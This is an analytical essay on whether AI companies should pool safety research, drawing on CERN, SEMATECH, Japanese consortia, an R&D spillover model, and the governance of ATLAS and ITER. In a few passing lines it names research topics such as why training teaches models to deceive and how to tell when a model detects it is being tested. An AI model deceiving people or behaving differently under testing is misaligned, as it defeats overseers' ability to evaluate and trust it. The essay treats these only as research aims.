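Nobody yet knows which methods will make advanced AI safe. If most of the money goes to one institution, its leaders' favourite theory may crowd out the others. Three companies with separate research teams might instead try three different approaches.

The Centre for Future Generations wants its laboratory to pursue several ambitious ideas at once, and would consider the laboratory a success even if only about a tenth of the projects met their goals. If ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

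The calculation depends on the projects failing for different reasons. Suppose all ten assume that researchers can read a model's reasoning in plain words. All ten will fail if models begin to reason in a form that nobody can read. Giving each project its own director helps, but the same leaders would still approve every plan, and they might keep choosing people who think as they do. A laboratory could reserve part of its budget for ideas its leaders had rejected, or let an independent panel choose some of the projects. It would also help if companies and universities kept enough money to pursue their own methods.

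### Whether the laboratory could open in time

Large scientific facilities take years to build. According to Chatham House, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed to CERN's Large Hadron Collider over a decade. If an AI laboratory took that long to build, the field would have changed completely by the time the laboratory opened.

A data centre is easier to build in stages than a particle accelerator. An accelerator is of little use until its ring is complete, but researchers can start work with a few thousand chips and add more later. They could also rent computing power during construction. Setting up the organisation legally need not take long either. A treaty organisation like CERN usually takes years to set up, but EuroHPC, which the EU created under its existing treaties, was operating ten months after it was proposed. EuroHPC later had problems hiring, however, which shows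 that an organisation can open quickly and still be far from fully staffed.

Companies might cause further delay by waiting for one another. Brundage suggests that they start with small contributions and take turns raising them. One company might offer 1% of its computing power, and if a second matched it, the first would raise its contribution to 3%. If the second refused to raise its own, the first could withdraw, having risked little. Companies could also sign a contract that takes effect only when enough of them have joined. Brundage thinks such an effort could be useful even with few members.

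The laboratory could also choose questions that stay relevant for longer. A test of one company's current model may be useless in a year, but an explanation of why training sometimes teaches models to deceive could apply to many later models. Such questions would suit the European plan's projects of five to seven years, though the project directors would have to replace equipment partway through, since AI chips last about four years on average.

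### How far the comparison with CERN holds

CERN began in 1954, when European governments wanted to rebuild science after the war and accelerators were becoming too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Belfield sees the same pattern in frontier AI, where universities and most start-ups can no longer afford the computers needed to train the best models.

The largest companies can still afford to train frontier models alone. Belfield estimated in 2024 that, if past trends continued, training one frontier model would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and that the data centre would cost about ten times as much. At that price, even the largest companies might have reason to build frontier models together. This gives weaker support to a shared laboratory that only studies safety, because most safety research costs much less than training a frontier model.

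CERN also produces the particle collisions that its physicists study, so no company can withhold them. A safety laboratory could buy large numbers of chips and still lack the models that matter most, because these belong to rival companies. The comparison with CERN is closer for experiments on models that the laboratory trains itself.

Even hostile states can work together at CERN because its discoveries have little immediate commercial or military value, whereas frontier AI has a great deal of both. Belfield concluded that a joint US–Chinese project to build frontier AI was neither feasible nor desirable, although Brundage hopes that China could take part once security was good enough. Research on safety tests would be easier to share than the models themselves. Chatham House warns that some dangers appear only when people use AI in a particular setting, so researchers at a central laboratory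 may not see them.

CERN remains a useful model for keeping a laboratory independent. Its founding treaty gives it legal protections and direct funding from member governments, which make it less vulnerable to political pressure than a national laboratory. An AI laboratory with the same status could keep its mission even if one member government changed its priorities, whereas the US AI Safety Institute lacked that protection. The laboratory would be less protected from the companies, because they could still withhold their models.

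Belfield prefers to compare a joint AI project with the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The United States led it, Lockheed Martin did much of the work, and allies paid for different levels of access to the technology and for earlier delivery of aircraft. This model allows for military secrets and private contractors, which CERN does not handle on the same scale. It is a less encouraging precedent on cost, since the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending. Governments also had more power over the manufacturer than they would have over AI companies, because only governments could buy the aircraft.

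## Whether pooling produces more safety research than working apart

Companies that set up a shared laboratory, a member-run body or a joint project expect to learn more about safety together than apart. Supporters say that rival developers repeat much of each other's work, for example when each writes its own questions to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also say that a joint budget can reduce free riding.

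Sceptics expect joint work to replace research that the companies would have done anyway, which economists call crowding out. A company can more easily shrink a safety team that costs millions a year once a joint body covers the same topics. Sceptics also worry that companies with a common programme will settle on the same methods and miss the same problems.

Lower spending does not always mean less knowledge, though. Suppose five companies each spend 10 on safety tests, including 6 on tests that all five run in much the same form. If a joint body runs those shared tests once, at a total cost of 6, total spending falls from 50 to 26 and the companies learn as much as before. Each company saves 4.8, which it could spend on safety questions it had neglected or on its next product. The companies would lose knowledge only if they also cut the 4 that each spends on its own tests.

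### When two companies do more research together

The usual starting point for this question is a model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two companies sell the same product. Research lowers their production costs, and part of what each discovers benefits the other without payment. This part is the spillover, β, which runs from 0 (nothing leaks) to 1 (everything does). The model has four steps:

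1. The companies do x₁ and x₂ of research. The first company's cost per unit falls from A to A − x₁ − βx₂. Its research costs γx₁²/2, so doing twice as much costs four times as much.
2. The companies then choose how much to produce. If they produce Q in total, the price is a − bQ.
3. Each chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. The first company's output is [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] ÷ 3b.
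4. Both foresee step 3 when they choose their research. They can choose it separately, each maximising its own profit, or jointly, maximising their combined profit. Either way, they still compete when they sell.

The term 2β − 1 in step 3 measures how one company's research affects its rival's output. The research lowers the company's own costs, so it takes sales from its rival. But the research also leaks to the rival and lowers its costs too. The rival's output rises only if β is greater than one half.

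A company deciding alone ignores this effect and counts only what research does for its own output, 2 − β. Two companies deciding jointly add the two effects together: (2 − β) + (2β − 1) = 1 + β. Each company's research is then:

- Deciding apart: (a − A)(2 − β) ÷ [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- Deciding jointly: (a − A)(1 + β) ÷ [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The second amount is larger when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, which again means β is above one half. Suppose, for illustration, that a = 100, A = 50, b = 1 and γ = 2.

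| Spillover (β) | How the companies choose research | Research by each | Total output | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Apart | 13.2 | 43.9 | 308 |
| 0.2 | Jointly | 7.9 | 39.7 | 331 |
| 0.8 | Apart | 8.8 | 43.9 | 404 |
| 0.8 | Jointly | 15.6 | 52.1 | 434 |

Companies that decide jointly how much research to do end up doing 40% less than they would separately if little of it leaks to competitors, and 78% more if most of it does. They earn more by deciding jointly in both cases, but when little leaks, they do so by avoiding an expensive race, and their customers get less of the product at a higher price. Companies' eagerness to join a research body is therefore weak evidence that the body will produce more research.

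The higher figure also depends on both companies keeping their word. With a spillover of 0.8, a company that expected its rival to do 15.6 would earn the most by doing only 9.4 itself.

So far the companies have agreed only on how much research to do, which leaves the spillover unchanged. A joint body can also raise the spillover by passing results between members. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in a correction published under the same title, gave integrated laboratories as an example in which β could reach 1. If the companies with a spillover of 0.2 shared everything and set a joint budget, each would do 20 units of research, compared with 13.2 when working apart. If they shared everything but each still decided alone how much to do, each would do only 7.1. Each would then cut its costs by 14.3, including the benefit of its rival's research, compared with 15.8 when working apart. A shared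 laboratory that relies on voluntary contributions could therefore leave its members with slightly less knowledge than if they had worked apart.

The 1990 correction also changed a conclusion about small spillovers. When β is 0.4 or less, companies that decide everything separately come closest to the amount of research that would be best for society, but still do too little.

### How well the model fits safety research

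Parts of the model describe AI companies fairly well. The leading developers sell similar products and learn from one another's papers and former staff. Rising costs are also plausible, because a company that wants to double its safety research quickly has to compete for a small number of experienced people.

The assumption that research cuts production costs fits safety research less well. Some safety research does cut costs. For example, a more accurate monitor gives staff fewer false alarms to check. But most of it aims to prevent harm, often to people who are not customers. Whether the threshold of one half still applies depends on how customers respond. If they choose the safer model, safety research works much like cost-cutting research, because a company that does it takes sales from its rival.

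If customers barely notice the improvement, a company loses nothing when its rival becomes safer. It may even gain, since an accident at the rival could bring stricter rules for everyone. The lost sales that produced the −1 in 2β − 1 then disappear, and joint decisions lead to more research whenever the spillover is above zero. Research on rare catastrophes is closer to this case than work on making a chatbot more polite. However, companies deciding jointly still count only the benefits to themselves, so they may do less research than would be best for the public.

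The size of the spillover also varies by topic. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected general, early-stage research to spill over more than applied development. A published explanation of why training makes models deceptive could help every developer. A method that relies on one model's inner workings would help rivals less, and companies guard those details.

The model also has only two identical companies and assumes that every unit of research succeeds. It cannot show what happens when a market leader has more to lose than the others, or when nobody knows which method will work.

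### How SEMATECH pooled research among chipmakers

In 1987 fourteen US chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH, a consortium to improve their manufacturing. Japanese companies had been taking their market share, and the US government feared that its armed forces would come to depend on foreign suppliers. SEMATECH's budget was roughly $200 million a year, and the Department of Defense paid just under half.

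*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member of Sematech, the US chipmakers' research consortium, paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The limits favoured large companies. A company with sales of $50 million paid 2% of them, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Some smaller chipmakers said they could not afford the fee or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

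Members lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, each for six to 30 months, to work at its plant in Austin, Texas. Several member executives later told government auditors that the technology had spread most easily through personal contact. SEMATECH did not design chips, and its rules barred it from selling them. Members remained free to do as much of their own research as they liked.

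At first SEMATECH did much of its research itself. It bought manufacturing equipment, experimented with it and passed the results to members. One early goal was to shrink circuit lines from 0.80 to 0.25 microns so that more circuits would fit on each chip. Around 1990 it began to pay equipment makers to develop better machines instead. It spent less than $30 million on such projects in 1989 and about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. According to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*, the suppliers also formed their own association, which had a seat on SEMATECH's board.

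The change gave rival members a safer subject to work on, because a more reliable machine helped all of them and none had to reveal how it made its most advanced chips. But it disappointed companies that had joined for help with those chips. LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in January 1992 and Harris a year later, complaining that SEMATECH had abandoned its original purpose in order to give cash to equipment makers.

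SEMATECH also had trouble keeping the benefits for members. Under its original rules, suppliers had to wait a year before selling non-members equipment developed with its help. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

Most SEMATECH members seemed satisfied. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. The US industry also recovered, but Irwin and Klenow warn against giving SEMATECH most of the credit. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had moved from memory chips towards microprocessors.

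### Whether SEMATECH crowded out its members' own research

Irwin and Klenow estimated how SEMATECH changed its members' total research spending, including their payments to the consortium. Using accounts from 1970 to 1993, they compared research spending as a share of sales across 71 US companies, six of which had been members. They adjusted for lasting differences between companies, each company's age and its spending the year before, and good and bad years for the industry.

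Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership in Sematech, the US semiconductor research consortium, lowered companies' research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales. In 1991 the members in the sample spent 10.6% of their sales on research. Using a middle figure of 1.4%, Irwin and Klenow calculated that these companies would have spent 12% if they had not joined, which is about $300 million more that year.

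Members' research budgets rose on average from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. The $300 million estimate therefore depends on the two groups being comparable. If SEMATECH prompted non-members to spend more, some of the gap would come from their extra spending rather than from any saving by members.

Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations of SEMATECH's purpose. If it committed members to research they would otherwise have left to others, their total spending should have risen. If it let them share work each would otherwise have done separately, their spending should have fallen without any loss of knowledge. They concluded that the evidence favoured the sharing explanation. They added that sharing gave the government no reason to subsidise SEMATECH, because companies would gain from it even without a subsidy.

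Members may instead have used SEMATECH's results, half paid for by taxpayers, as a reason to do less research of their own. Spending figures alone cannot rule this out. If members had merely stopped duplicating work, their productivity should have held up, but Irwin and Klenow's estimates were too imprecise to show whether it did. Members' profits rose relative to sales, as the sharing explanation predicts, but by 5–7 percentage points, much more than the research savings could explain.

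Flamm and Wang dispute both Irwin and Klenow's numbers and their interpretation. They found that only 11 of the 71 companies made a broad range of chips, as all six members did, while 12 were not directly involved in making chips. Irwin and Klenow also swapped two sets of results in their main table and misreported one estimate as a fall of 1.04 percentage points instead of about 0.01. Flamm and Wang removed unsuitable companies, added 46 others and extended the data to 1998. Some versions of their calculation still showed a clear fall in members' research spending. Others, designed to correct a bias in the original method, were too imprecise to rule out no effect. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research spending somewhat.

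They also argued that a fall in spending cannot show why companies cooperate. Companies that commit to a joint budget may do less research if the spillover is small, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. Sharing can also make companies spend more. Suppose two companies each need to do preliminary research costing 6 before they can start their own project, which costs 3 and earns 8. Alone, each would pay 9 to earn 8, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each pays 3 for its share and 3 for its own project, and makes a profit of 2. Their total spending rises from nothing to 12. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* reaches a similar result with a model in which companies do both joint and separate research, and each kind makes the other more productive.

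A realistic simulated office for testing AI agents is a plausible example from AI safety. It might cost too much for one team to build, but if a joint body built it, each company could afford to study how its own agents behave there.

The strongest evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that its members carried on after the government stopped paying in 1996, and contributed more than before. They evidently thought the research was worth its full price, although that does not show whether the public got more research than it would have otherwise.

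### What Japanese consortia produced

One consortium can succeed or fail for reasons of its own, so it helps to compare many. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara compared about 145 consortia that Japan's government sponsored and that began between 1980 and 1992. They measured results by patents instead of spending. Japan's patent office identified the types of patent closest to each consortium's goals, and they counted members' applications for those types before, during and after the project. They compared members with similar companies that had not taken part, and checked the results against patents granted in the United States, which Japanese companies usually sought only for their most promising ideas.

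Members patented more in the chosen fields than the comparison companies did, but the increase was only about 5% in the strictest calculation, which allowed for lasting differences between companies and between projects. Members' patenting rose again around the time many projects ended, so part of the benefit seems to have come late. Before 1990 the government often assigned patents from joint research to the consortium itself, and Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies had been saving their best discoveries until they could own them.

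The study then asked why some consortia did better than others:

- **Spillovers.** Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies and so could learn more from one another. The researchers scored the similarity of members' patents from 0 to 1. In their most demanding test, an increase of 0.1 went with about 11% more US patents. This was one of their most reliable findings.
- **Basic research.** Consortia that research managers described as more basic had better results. This finding also held up well, although it came from a survey covering a smaller group of projects.
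- **Competition between members.** Consortia tended to do worse when members sold the same products. However, the effect became too uncertain to distinguish from zero in the stricter tests.
- **Central organisation.** Consortia with more centralised research did no better or worse than those whose members worked mainly in their own laboratories.
- **Money.** In many of the calculations, larger budgets made little difference. The researchers took this as a sign that design matters more than money, but admitted that they had measured the budgets poorly.

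The result on central organisation weakens supporters' argument that a shared laboratory would gain from bringing researchers together, but not the argument that it could run experiments too large for any one company.

Unlike the evidence from SEMATECH, the Japanese evidence suggests that pooling does not crowd out companies' own research. In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) found that companies that took part in consortia often spent more on research as a result, and got more out of it. Interviews suggest this was partly because companies often ran a parallel project in-house when they thought a joint project had commercial promise, so that they could exploit the results quickly. These parallel projects also meant that pooling did not remove all the duplication.

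### Whether pooling narrows the choice of methods

Neither study can settle the sceptics' other worry, that pooling reduces the variety of research, because counts of patents or dollars don't measure how many different ideas companies were exploring. Duplication and variety are also hard to tell apart in advance. If two companies both build monitors for deceptive agents, one monitor may look redundant until the other fails.

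A joint body can unintentionally narrow the range of methods researchers pursue. Its board has to choose projects that most members will support, and members are most likely to agree on methods they already use. Shared tests can have the same effect. If every company measures progress with a test based on a model's written reasoning, a method that examines the model's internal calculations will look worse than it is. IFP's *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024) describes a comparable case in AI's history, in which researchers developed neural networks decades before chips designed for video games made the networks' promise clear.

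When IFP, a US think tank, proposed how to run a new national consortium for chip research, it warned that many existing consortia made only small improvements, and that a new one could become a low-risk subsidy for research that companies had already planned. IFP still supported consortia, but wanted a bolder one. It cited Imec, a research centre in Belgium, which for fifteen years brought chipmakers and toolmakers together to develop a type of transistor whose development none of them had a reason to organise alone. This kept a second technical route open, and in December 2023 Imec's transistors outperformed the industry's alternatives.

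Imec shows that a consortium can widen the choice of methods, but it is one success chosen by an advocate, so it does not show that consortia usually do. Companies working apart may also lack variety, because AI developers hire from the same universities, read the same papers and face similar deadlines. If they would all choose the same method on their own, a joint body that funds a neglected one adds variety even if it spends little.

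The danger is greatest when a joint body replaces the members' own research and its board funds only what the majority prefers. A joint body could set money aside for neglected methods and have a second team repeat important experiments without knowing the first team's results.

### Which safety research to pool

The case for pooling is strongest for basic research that many developers could use, such as why models learn to deceive or how to tell when a model has detected that it is being tested. Such research has large spillovers and is hard to turn into a product, and the Japanese consortia did best with work of this kind. Like the members of the more successful consortia, leading AI developers have similar technical knowledge. But they sell competing products, which makes pooling less promising for them than for the companies Japan's government brought together, which often did not compete.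 Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that basic research eases this problem, since even close rivals are not yet competing over its results.

Equipment is another good candidate for pooling. SEMATECH's members shared an interest in their suppliers, and AI companies also have suppliers of safety research, including outside organisations that write tests, build monitoring software and develop tools for examining models. The AI Safety Fund already pays some of them. SEMATECH's experience suggests that rivals can sustain such an arrangement, but that members who joined for help with their own hardest problems may leave.

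Companies have less reason to work together on adjusting safeguards for their own products. Much of that work depends on details they will not share, and the company that does it well may win customers. Joint decisions could then reduce research, as in the model's first case. Companies can still exchange warnings about particular flaws without merging the teams that fix them. When nobody knows which of several methods will work, they might share results and tests but keep separate research teams.

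The evidence from the chip industry is a better guide to how AI companies would behave than to how much safety they would gain. It shows that rivals can lend each other staff and pay into a common budget for years while still competing. But a chipmaker can see within months whether a new machine produces fewer faulty chips, and it keeps much of the benefit. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, cite their earlier estimate that most knowledge about producing chips stays inside the company that gains it, although a significant part spills over. By contrast, a safety method may help only by preventing an accident, so nobody sees the benefit, and much of it goes to the public. AI companies may therefore be quicker than chipmakers to cut their own research when a joint body offers a substitute, because fewer customers would notice.

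Patents would be a poor measure of safety research, since the most valuable result may be a warning that a model is unsafe. Spending is easier to count, but company accounts do not normally separate safety from other research. Irwin and Klenow had to estimate what SEMATECH's members would have spent without it. A joint safety body could make that estimate easier by asking each member to report how many staff and how much computing power it devotes to safety, before it joins and every year afterwards.

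## Who leads and how decisions are made

Once companies have agreed to pool some safety research, somebody has to choose the projects, deal with partners who fall behind and decide when to publish. Scientists have faced the same problems for decades in projects too large for one university or country, although few of them had a product whose sales would suffer from an unwelcome result. Several of their ways of running joint research have worked, and at least one went badly wrong.

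### Four types of scientific collaboration

The widest survey of such projects began in 1989 at the American Institute of Physics. Researchers interviewed over 450 scientists from nearly 60 collaborations, each involving at least three institutions (Warnow-Blewett, Genuth and Weart, 2001). The fields ranged from particle physics and astronomy to geophysics and medical physics. The researchers rarely found a way of working together that was specific to one field, although they had expected each field to have its own.

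*The organization of scientific collaborations* (Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum, 2002) sorted 53 of these collaborations into four types, ranging from bureaucratic to participatory. It used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups cases by their similarity across many characteristics. The details below come from Warnow-Blewett and colleagues, who reported a similar analysis of 46 of the collaborations but used different labels for the types.

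| Type | Rules and levels of authority | Scientific leader | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | Many formal rules and a clear hierarchy | Yes | Specialised |
| Leaderless | Less formal or less hierarchical | Never | Usually specialised |
| Non-specialised | Less formal or less hierarchical | Usually | Unspecialised |
| Participatory | Fewest rules and levels | Yes | Specialised |

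Nearly all the particle physics projects were participatory, while the other three types mostly mixed several fields. Chompalov and colleagues linked this to how much the members depended on one another. Where members needed each other to collect data, analyse it and announce results, they spread leadership more widely and had fewer formal rules. In particle physics, one team builds the part of a detector that tracks particles and another builds the part that measures their energy, and neither can discover much without the other's data. Astronomers who build a telescope together depend on one another less, because once it works each can observe a different star.

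Career concerns also affect how collaborations make decisions. Warnow-Blewett and colleagues found that scientists and their employers insisted on an equal say when a collaboration controlled how its members interpreted and presented results, but were more willing to let a few people decide when it only built equipment.

Chompalov and colleagues warned against treating particle physics as a model for science in general, and the warning applies to AI companies too. Particle physicists can manage with weak leaders partly because a collaboration has to convince an accelerator laboratory that it is well organised before it gets time on the accelerator. Collaborations also compete to make discoveries, so their members have little patience for long internal quarrels. AI companies do not need permission to experiment on their own models, and a company that dislikes a joint project may be content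 to let a quarrel continue.

### What went with success and with conflict

*Trust, conflict and performance in scientific collaborations* (Shrum, Chompalov and Genuth, 2001) found no relationship between trust and performance in the same 53 projects, although scientists often say that collaboration depends on trust. Trust was no higher when the partners already knew one another. Projects with more trust had less conflict, but conflict did not seem to do much harm, according to an American Scientist review (2008) of the researchers' later book.

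*Structures of Scientific Collaboration* (Shrum, Genuth and Chompalov, 2007) argues that formal rules reduce the need for trust and leave scientists freer to work independently. For example, if one AI company doubts that another will delete the first company's data after a joint test, an outside technician can delete the data and sign a record of the deletion, so the first company doesn't have to rely on its rival's honesty. This is encouraging for companies that have good reason to distrust each other. They will probably need more rules than physicists do, since *How experiments begin* (Genuth, Chompalov and Shrum, 2000) found that collaborations that had more trouble forming became more formal.

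In the study, participants were more likely to consider their collaboration successful if it avoided sharing data, perhaps because they had less to argue about. A body that exists to exchange warnings cannot avoid sharing information, although companies could keep their raw logs and share only what they learned from them. The study also measured success largely by participants' opinions, and scientists can be pleased with a project that discovered little. The sample left out projects that broke up before they received any resources, so it cannot show what stops a collaboration from getting started.

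Warnow-Blewett and colleagues describe four groups of universities that built observatories. Two groups hired a professional project manager with the power to choose contractors. A third had an astronomer coordinate the contractors but left the hiring to the member universities. When one contractor ran into difficulties, the others let their schedules slip too, and the astronomer could not dismiss any of them. In the fourth group, scientists managed the work themselves and relied on students for some of the building. The only group to finish on time and on budget had a professional manager. Four cases cannot prove much, but the third illustrates the problem with making someone responsible for a result without giving him authority over the people producing it.

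### How ATLAS governs itself

ATLAS, one of the detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, helped to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. The collaboration that runs it has about 6,000 members from 248 institutes in 41 countries, according to *The ATLAS Experiment at CERN* (Hoecker, 2026), a talk given at a meeting of people who build open AI models. Andreas Hoecker led ATLAS until March 2025, so he knows it well but is not a neutral judge of it.

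The ATLAS collaboration board sets policy and elects the leaders, with one vote for each institute, whatever its size. The main leader is the spokesperson, who directs the daily work. According to ATLAS's *The Collaboration*, the board elects a spokesperson every two years, and nobody can serve more than two terms. Hoecker's successor, Stéphane Willocq, had been his deputy and had earlier chaired the publications committee, ATLAS (2025) reported. Short terms therefore need not lead to inexperienced spokespersons.

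The spokesperson works with an executive board of people who run parts of the detector or activities such as computing and data analysis. The collaboration board elects or endorses them all. Most members still work for their own universities and laboratories, and Hoecker says there is typically no formal line management, so a spokesperson cannot, for example, order a German university's engineers to work faster.

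A separate body, the resources review board, approves the budgets. CERN chairs the board, which is made up of the national agencies that pay for the experiment. It meets twice a year to review progress and approve spending, usually by consensus. An institute can therefore vote on scientific policy but cannot commit another country's money.

The agencies mostly promise parts and services instead of fixed sums. A memorandum of understanding lists what each will deliver. If an agency promises magnets that it expects to cost 10 million Swiss francs and they cost 13 million, it normally has to pay the other 3 million itself. Members also pay into a common fund for items that no particular member would supply, such as the structures that hold the detector in place. Wells (2022), in *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations*, adds that members share the running costs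 according to how many authors with doctorates each has.

These memoranda depend heavily on goodwill. One between ATLAS and a US university states that it creates no legal contractual obligation. CERN's *MoU for M&O* (2002), which covers another experiment, CMS, is not legally binding either. CERN does have binding general conditions for anyone who takes part in an experiment there, but if a university delivers a component late, its partners are unlikely to sue. The university would instead have to explain the delay to colleagues and funders whose help it will need again.

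### Late components and technical disputes

When a component runs into trouble, ATLAS's response has several steps:

1. The technical coordinator or the spokesperson starts an internal review to find the cause and begin repairs.
2. A committee of independent experts, which compares progress with agreed milestones, reports the failure to CERN and the funding agencies.
3. The spokesperson negotiates a solution with the institutes involved. Another team might take over some of the work, for example, or the collaboration might accept a simpler design.
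4. The spokesperson reports the result to the resources review board. Any change to the schedule also needs the agreement of CERN's technical groups and directors.

The second step matters because it does not rely on the late team to report its own delay. If outsiders reported missed dates to every member, an AI company that had promised to give a joint body access to a model by March would find it harder to miss that deadline without the other members knowing.

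Disputes over technology can be more painful, since the losing team may have spent years on its design. Hoecker advises collaborations to publish their criteria, timetable and decision method before anyone argues for an option. Otherwise people will suspect that the leaders chose the criteria to suit the winner. He also concedes that expert reviewers too rarely recommend stopping a weak project. Consensus makes this worse, because the people whose project would end have to agree.

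ATLAS overran its construction budget by 15%, a good result for a machine that nobody had built before. Members had agreed on 475 million francs and needed another 72 million, not counting their own staff. Jenni (2002), reporting to the funding agencies for ATLAS, blamed new technical developments, higher prices in industry and the detector's complexity.

Hoecker advised the AI developers to collaborate only when a project is too big for one group, choose leaders for their expertise, deliver what they promise, and prefer a sound solution now to a perfect one that arrives too late. He also recommended a neutral, stable institution as a host. His emphasis on trust seems to conflict with Shrum and colleagues' findings, but much of what he recommends for building trust is clear procedure. Trust may also matter more at ATLAS than in most projects because its agreements are so hard to enforce.

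### CERN's council of states

ATLAS is run democratically, but the physicists who use CERN, its host laboratory, do not elect the laboratory's head. CERN's highest authority is a council to which each of the 25 member states sends two delegates. According to Wells (2024), in *Large Collaborative international scientific endeavours and open science*, the council appoints the director-general, approves the budget and sets scientific policy.

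The two systems interact when physicists propose an experiment. Independent experts first examine the science. A board chaired by the director-general then considers their advice, the cost and the demands on CERN's staff. The council makes the final decision when it approves the laboratory's five-year plan. For the Large Hadron Collider, CERN received four proposals for general-purpose detectors. Two of the teams merged in 1992 to form ATLAS, and another proposal became CMS.

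CERN's member states pay for the accelerators through a central budget, so the director-general can hire staff and buy equipment without asking each country to supply a part. Experiments such as ATLAS depend on this arrangement, and would still have a tunnel, electricity and a working accelerator if their members fell out with each other. A joint AI safety body could work similarly, with paying members funding shared computers and a permanent office, and the researchers who use them electing their own scientific leaders. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" usually include a council like CERN's but give less detail about how scientific leaders would be elected.

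### How divided authority held up ITER

China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building the ITER fusion reactor together in France. As at ATLAS, the members contribute mostly parts, which each buys through a domestic agency. A central ITER Organization designs and assembles the reactor.

This arrangement causes trouble whenever the design changes. If the central designers move a pipe and one country's component no longer fits, that country's agency asks who will pay for the alteration, its supplier asks for more time, and other countries' parts have to wait. ITER's director-general was responsible for the schedule but did not control the agencies or their money. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* describes an almost endless exchange between the central organisation, member countries and suppliers, which had already cost tens of millions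 of euros.

ITER also built national loyalties into its management. Each member supplied a deputy director-general, who both ran a large department and represented that member. His duties conflicted when a change would help the project but cost his country money. Japan had the right to name the first director-general because it had lost the contest to host the reactor, and the partners later let it name the second, Osamu Motojima. He complained that he could not always appoint the best-qualified people regardless of nationality. The chairman of the ITER Council replied that Motojima had the power but was not always willing to resist political pressure, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014).

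ITER's founding agreement requires an outside assessment of its management every two years. The 2013 assessors, led by William Madia, a former head of two US national laboratories, warned that the project "could drift out of control". They called its leadership weak and its decision-making poorly defined, and thought its academic culture encouraged long debates. Science (2014) reported that by then the expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020 and the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion. An assessment two years earlier had made many of the same criticisms, but ITER's council did too little about them.

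This time the assessors told the council to start acting like a board of directors. They made 11 recommendations, including a new director-general, fewer senior managers, a simpler bureaucracy and a realistic schedule (Fusion Power Associates, *ITER Council Focuses on Management*, 2014). In February 2014 the council unanimously approved reforms in response to all 11. A US senator's threat to cut off American funding had given it a more pressing reason to act. In March 2015 the council appointed Bernard Bigot as director-general and endorsed his action plan (Fusion for Energy, *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*). New management did not end the delays, and in 2024 ITER postponed the start of research operations to 2034, partly because of faulty components and the pandemic.

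Contributions in kind worked for ATLAS, so they cannot fully explain ITER's troubles. ATLAS had a host with decades of experience, and its members chose leaders they thought could do the job. ITER had to create a laboratory, a design and a working culture at once, and it distributed senior posts by nationality. It is also a much larger machine, with nuclear safety rules to satisfy, and might have run late under any management. ITER's members were bound by a treaty and ATLAS's only by memoranda, but the treaty did not make ITER's members cooperate any better.

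### How the voting rule changes what gets approved

Suppose a joint safety body has six members, and each approves a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that the proposal passes depends on how many votes it needs:

- All six: 0.9⁶ = 53%.
- At least five: add 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1, the chance that exactly one member refuses. The total is 89%.
- At least four: add 15 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1², the chance that exactly two refuse. The total is 98%.

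Under unanimity, nearly half of the proposals fail even though each member supports nine out of ten. More proposals fail as the body grows, and with ten members only 35% would pass. If each of ATLAS's 248 institutes had a 99% chance of approving a proposal, all of them would approve it 8% of the time. These calculations leave out discussion and amendment. ATLAS can still seek consensus because its members discuss and amend a proposal until few people object.

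Real votes are not independent, because members often have the same reason to refuse. For example, all six may object to a study that measures how often their own monitors fail, though none may object to a study of public models. Suppose 80% of proposals are routine, and each member approves them with probability 0.99. The other 20% are sensitive, and each member approves those with probability 0.54. On average, a member still approves 90% of proposals.

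| Votes needed | Routine proposals that pass | Sensitive proposals that pass | All proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of six | 94% | 2% | 76% |
| Five of six | 99.9% | 15% | 83% |
| Four of six | Almost 100% | 42% | 88% |

Unanimity blocks nearly all the sensitive proposals, which may be the studies the public most needs, although it now looks much less harmful overall because three-quarters of proposals pass. A body could accurately report a high approval rate without ever examining its own members. The recorded rate may be even higher, because staff soon learn not to propose studies that will be voted down.

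Business ties also link members' votes. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. If six members always voted as three pairs, a rule requiring five votes would in effect require all six, because one opposing pair would leave only four.

### Weighted votes, independent directors and limited vetoes

Companies that pay more may want more votes. For example, six members might pay 30%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5% of the budget and have votes in proportion. If a proposal needs 75% of the votes, the largest payer can block it alone. If it needs 60%, no member has a veto, but the three largest can pass anything they agree on. This may be reasonable for buying computers, since those three pay most of the bill. The smaller members would find it harder to accept if members also voted this way on whether to publish a study of the smaller members' models.

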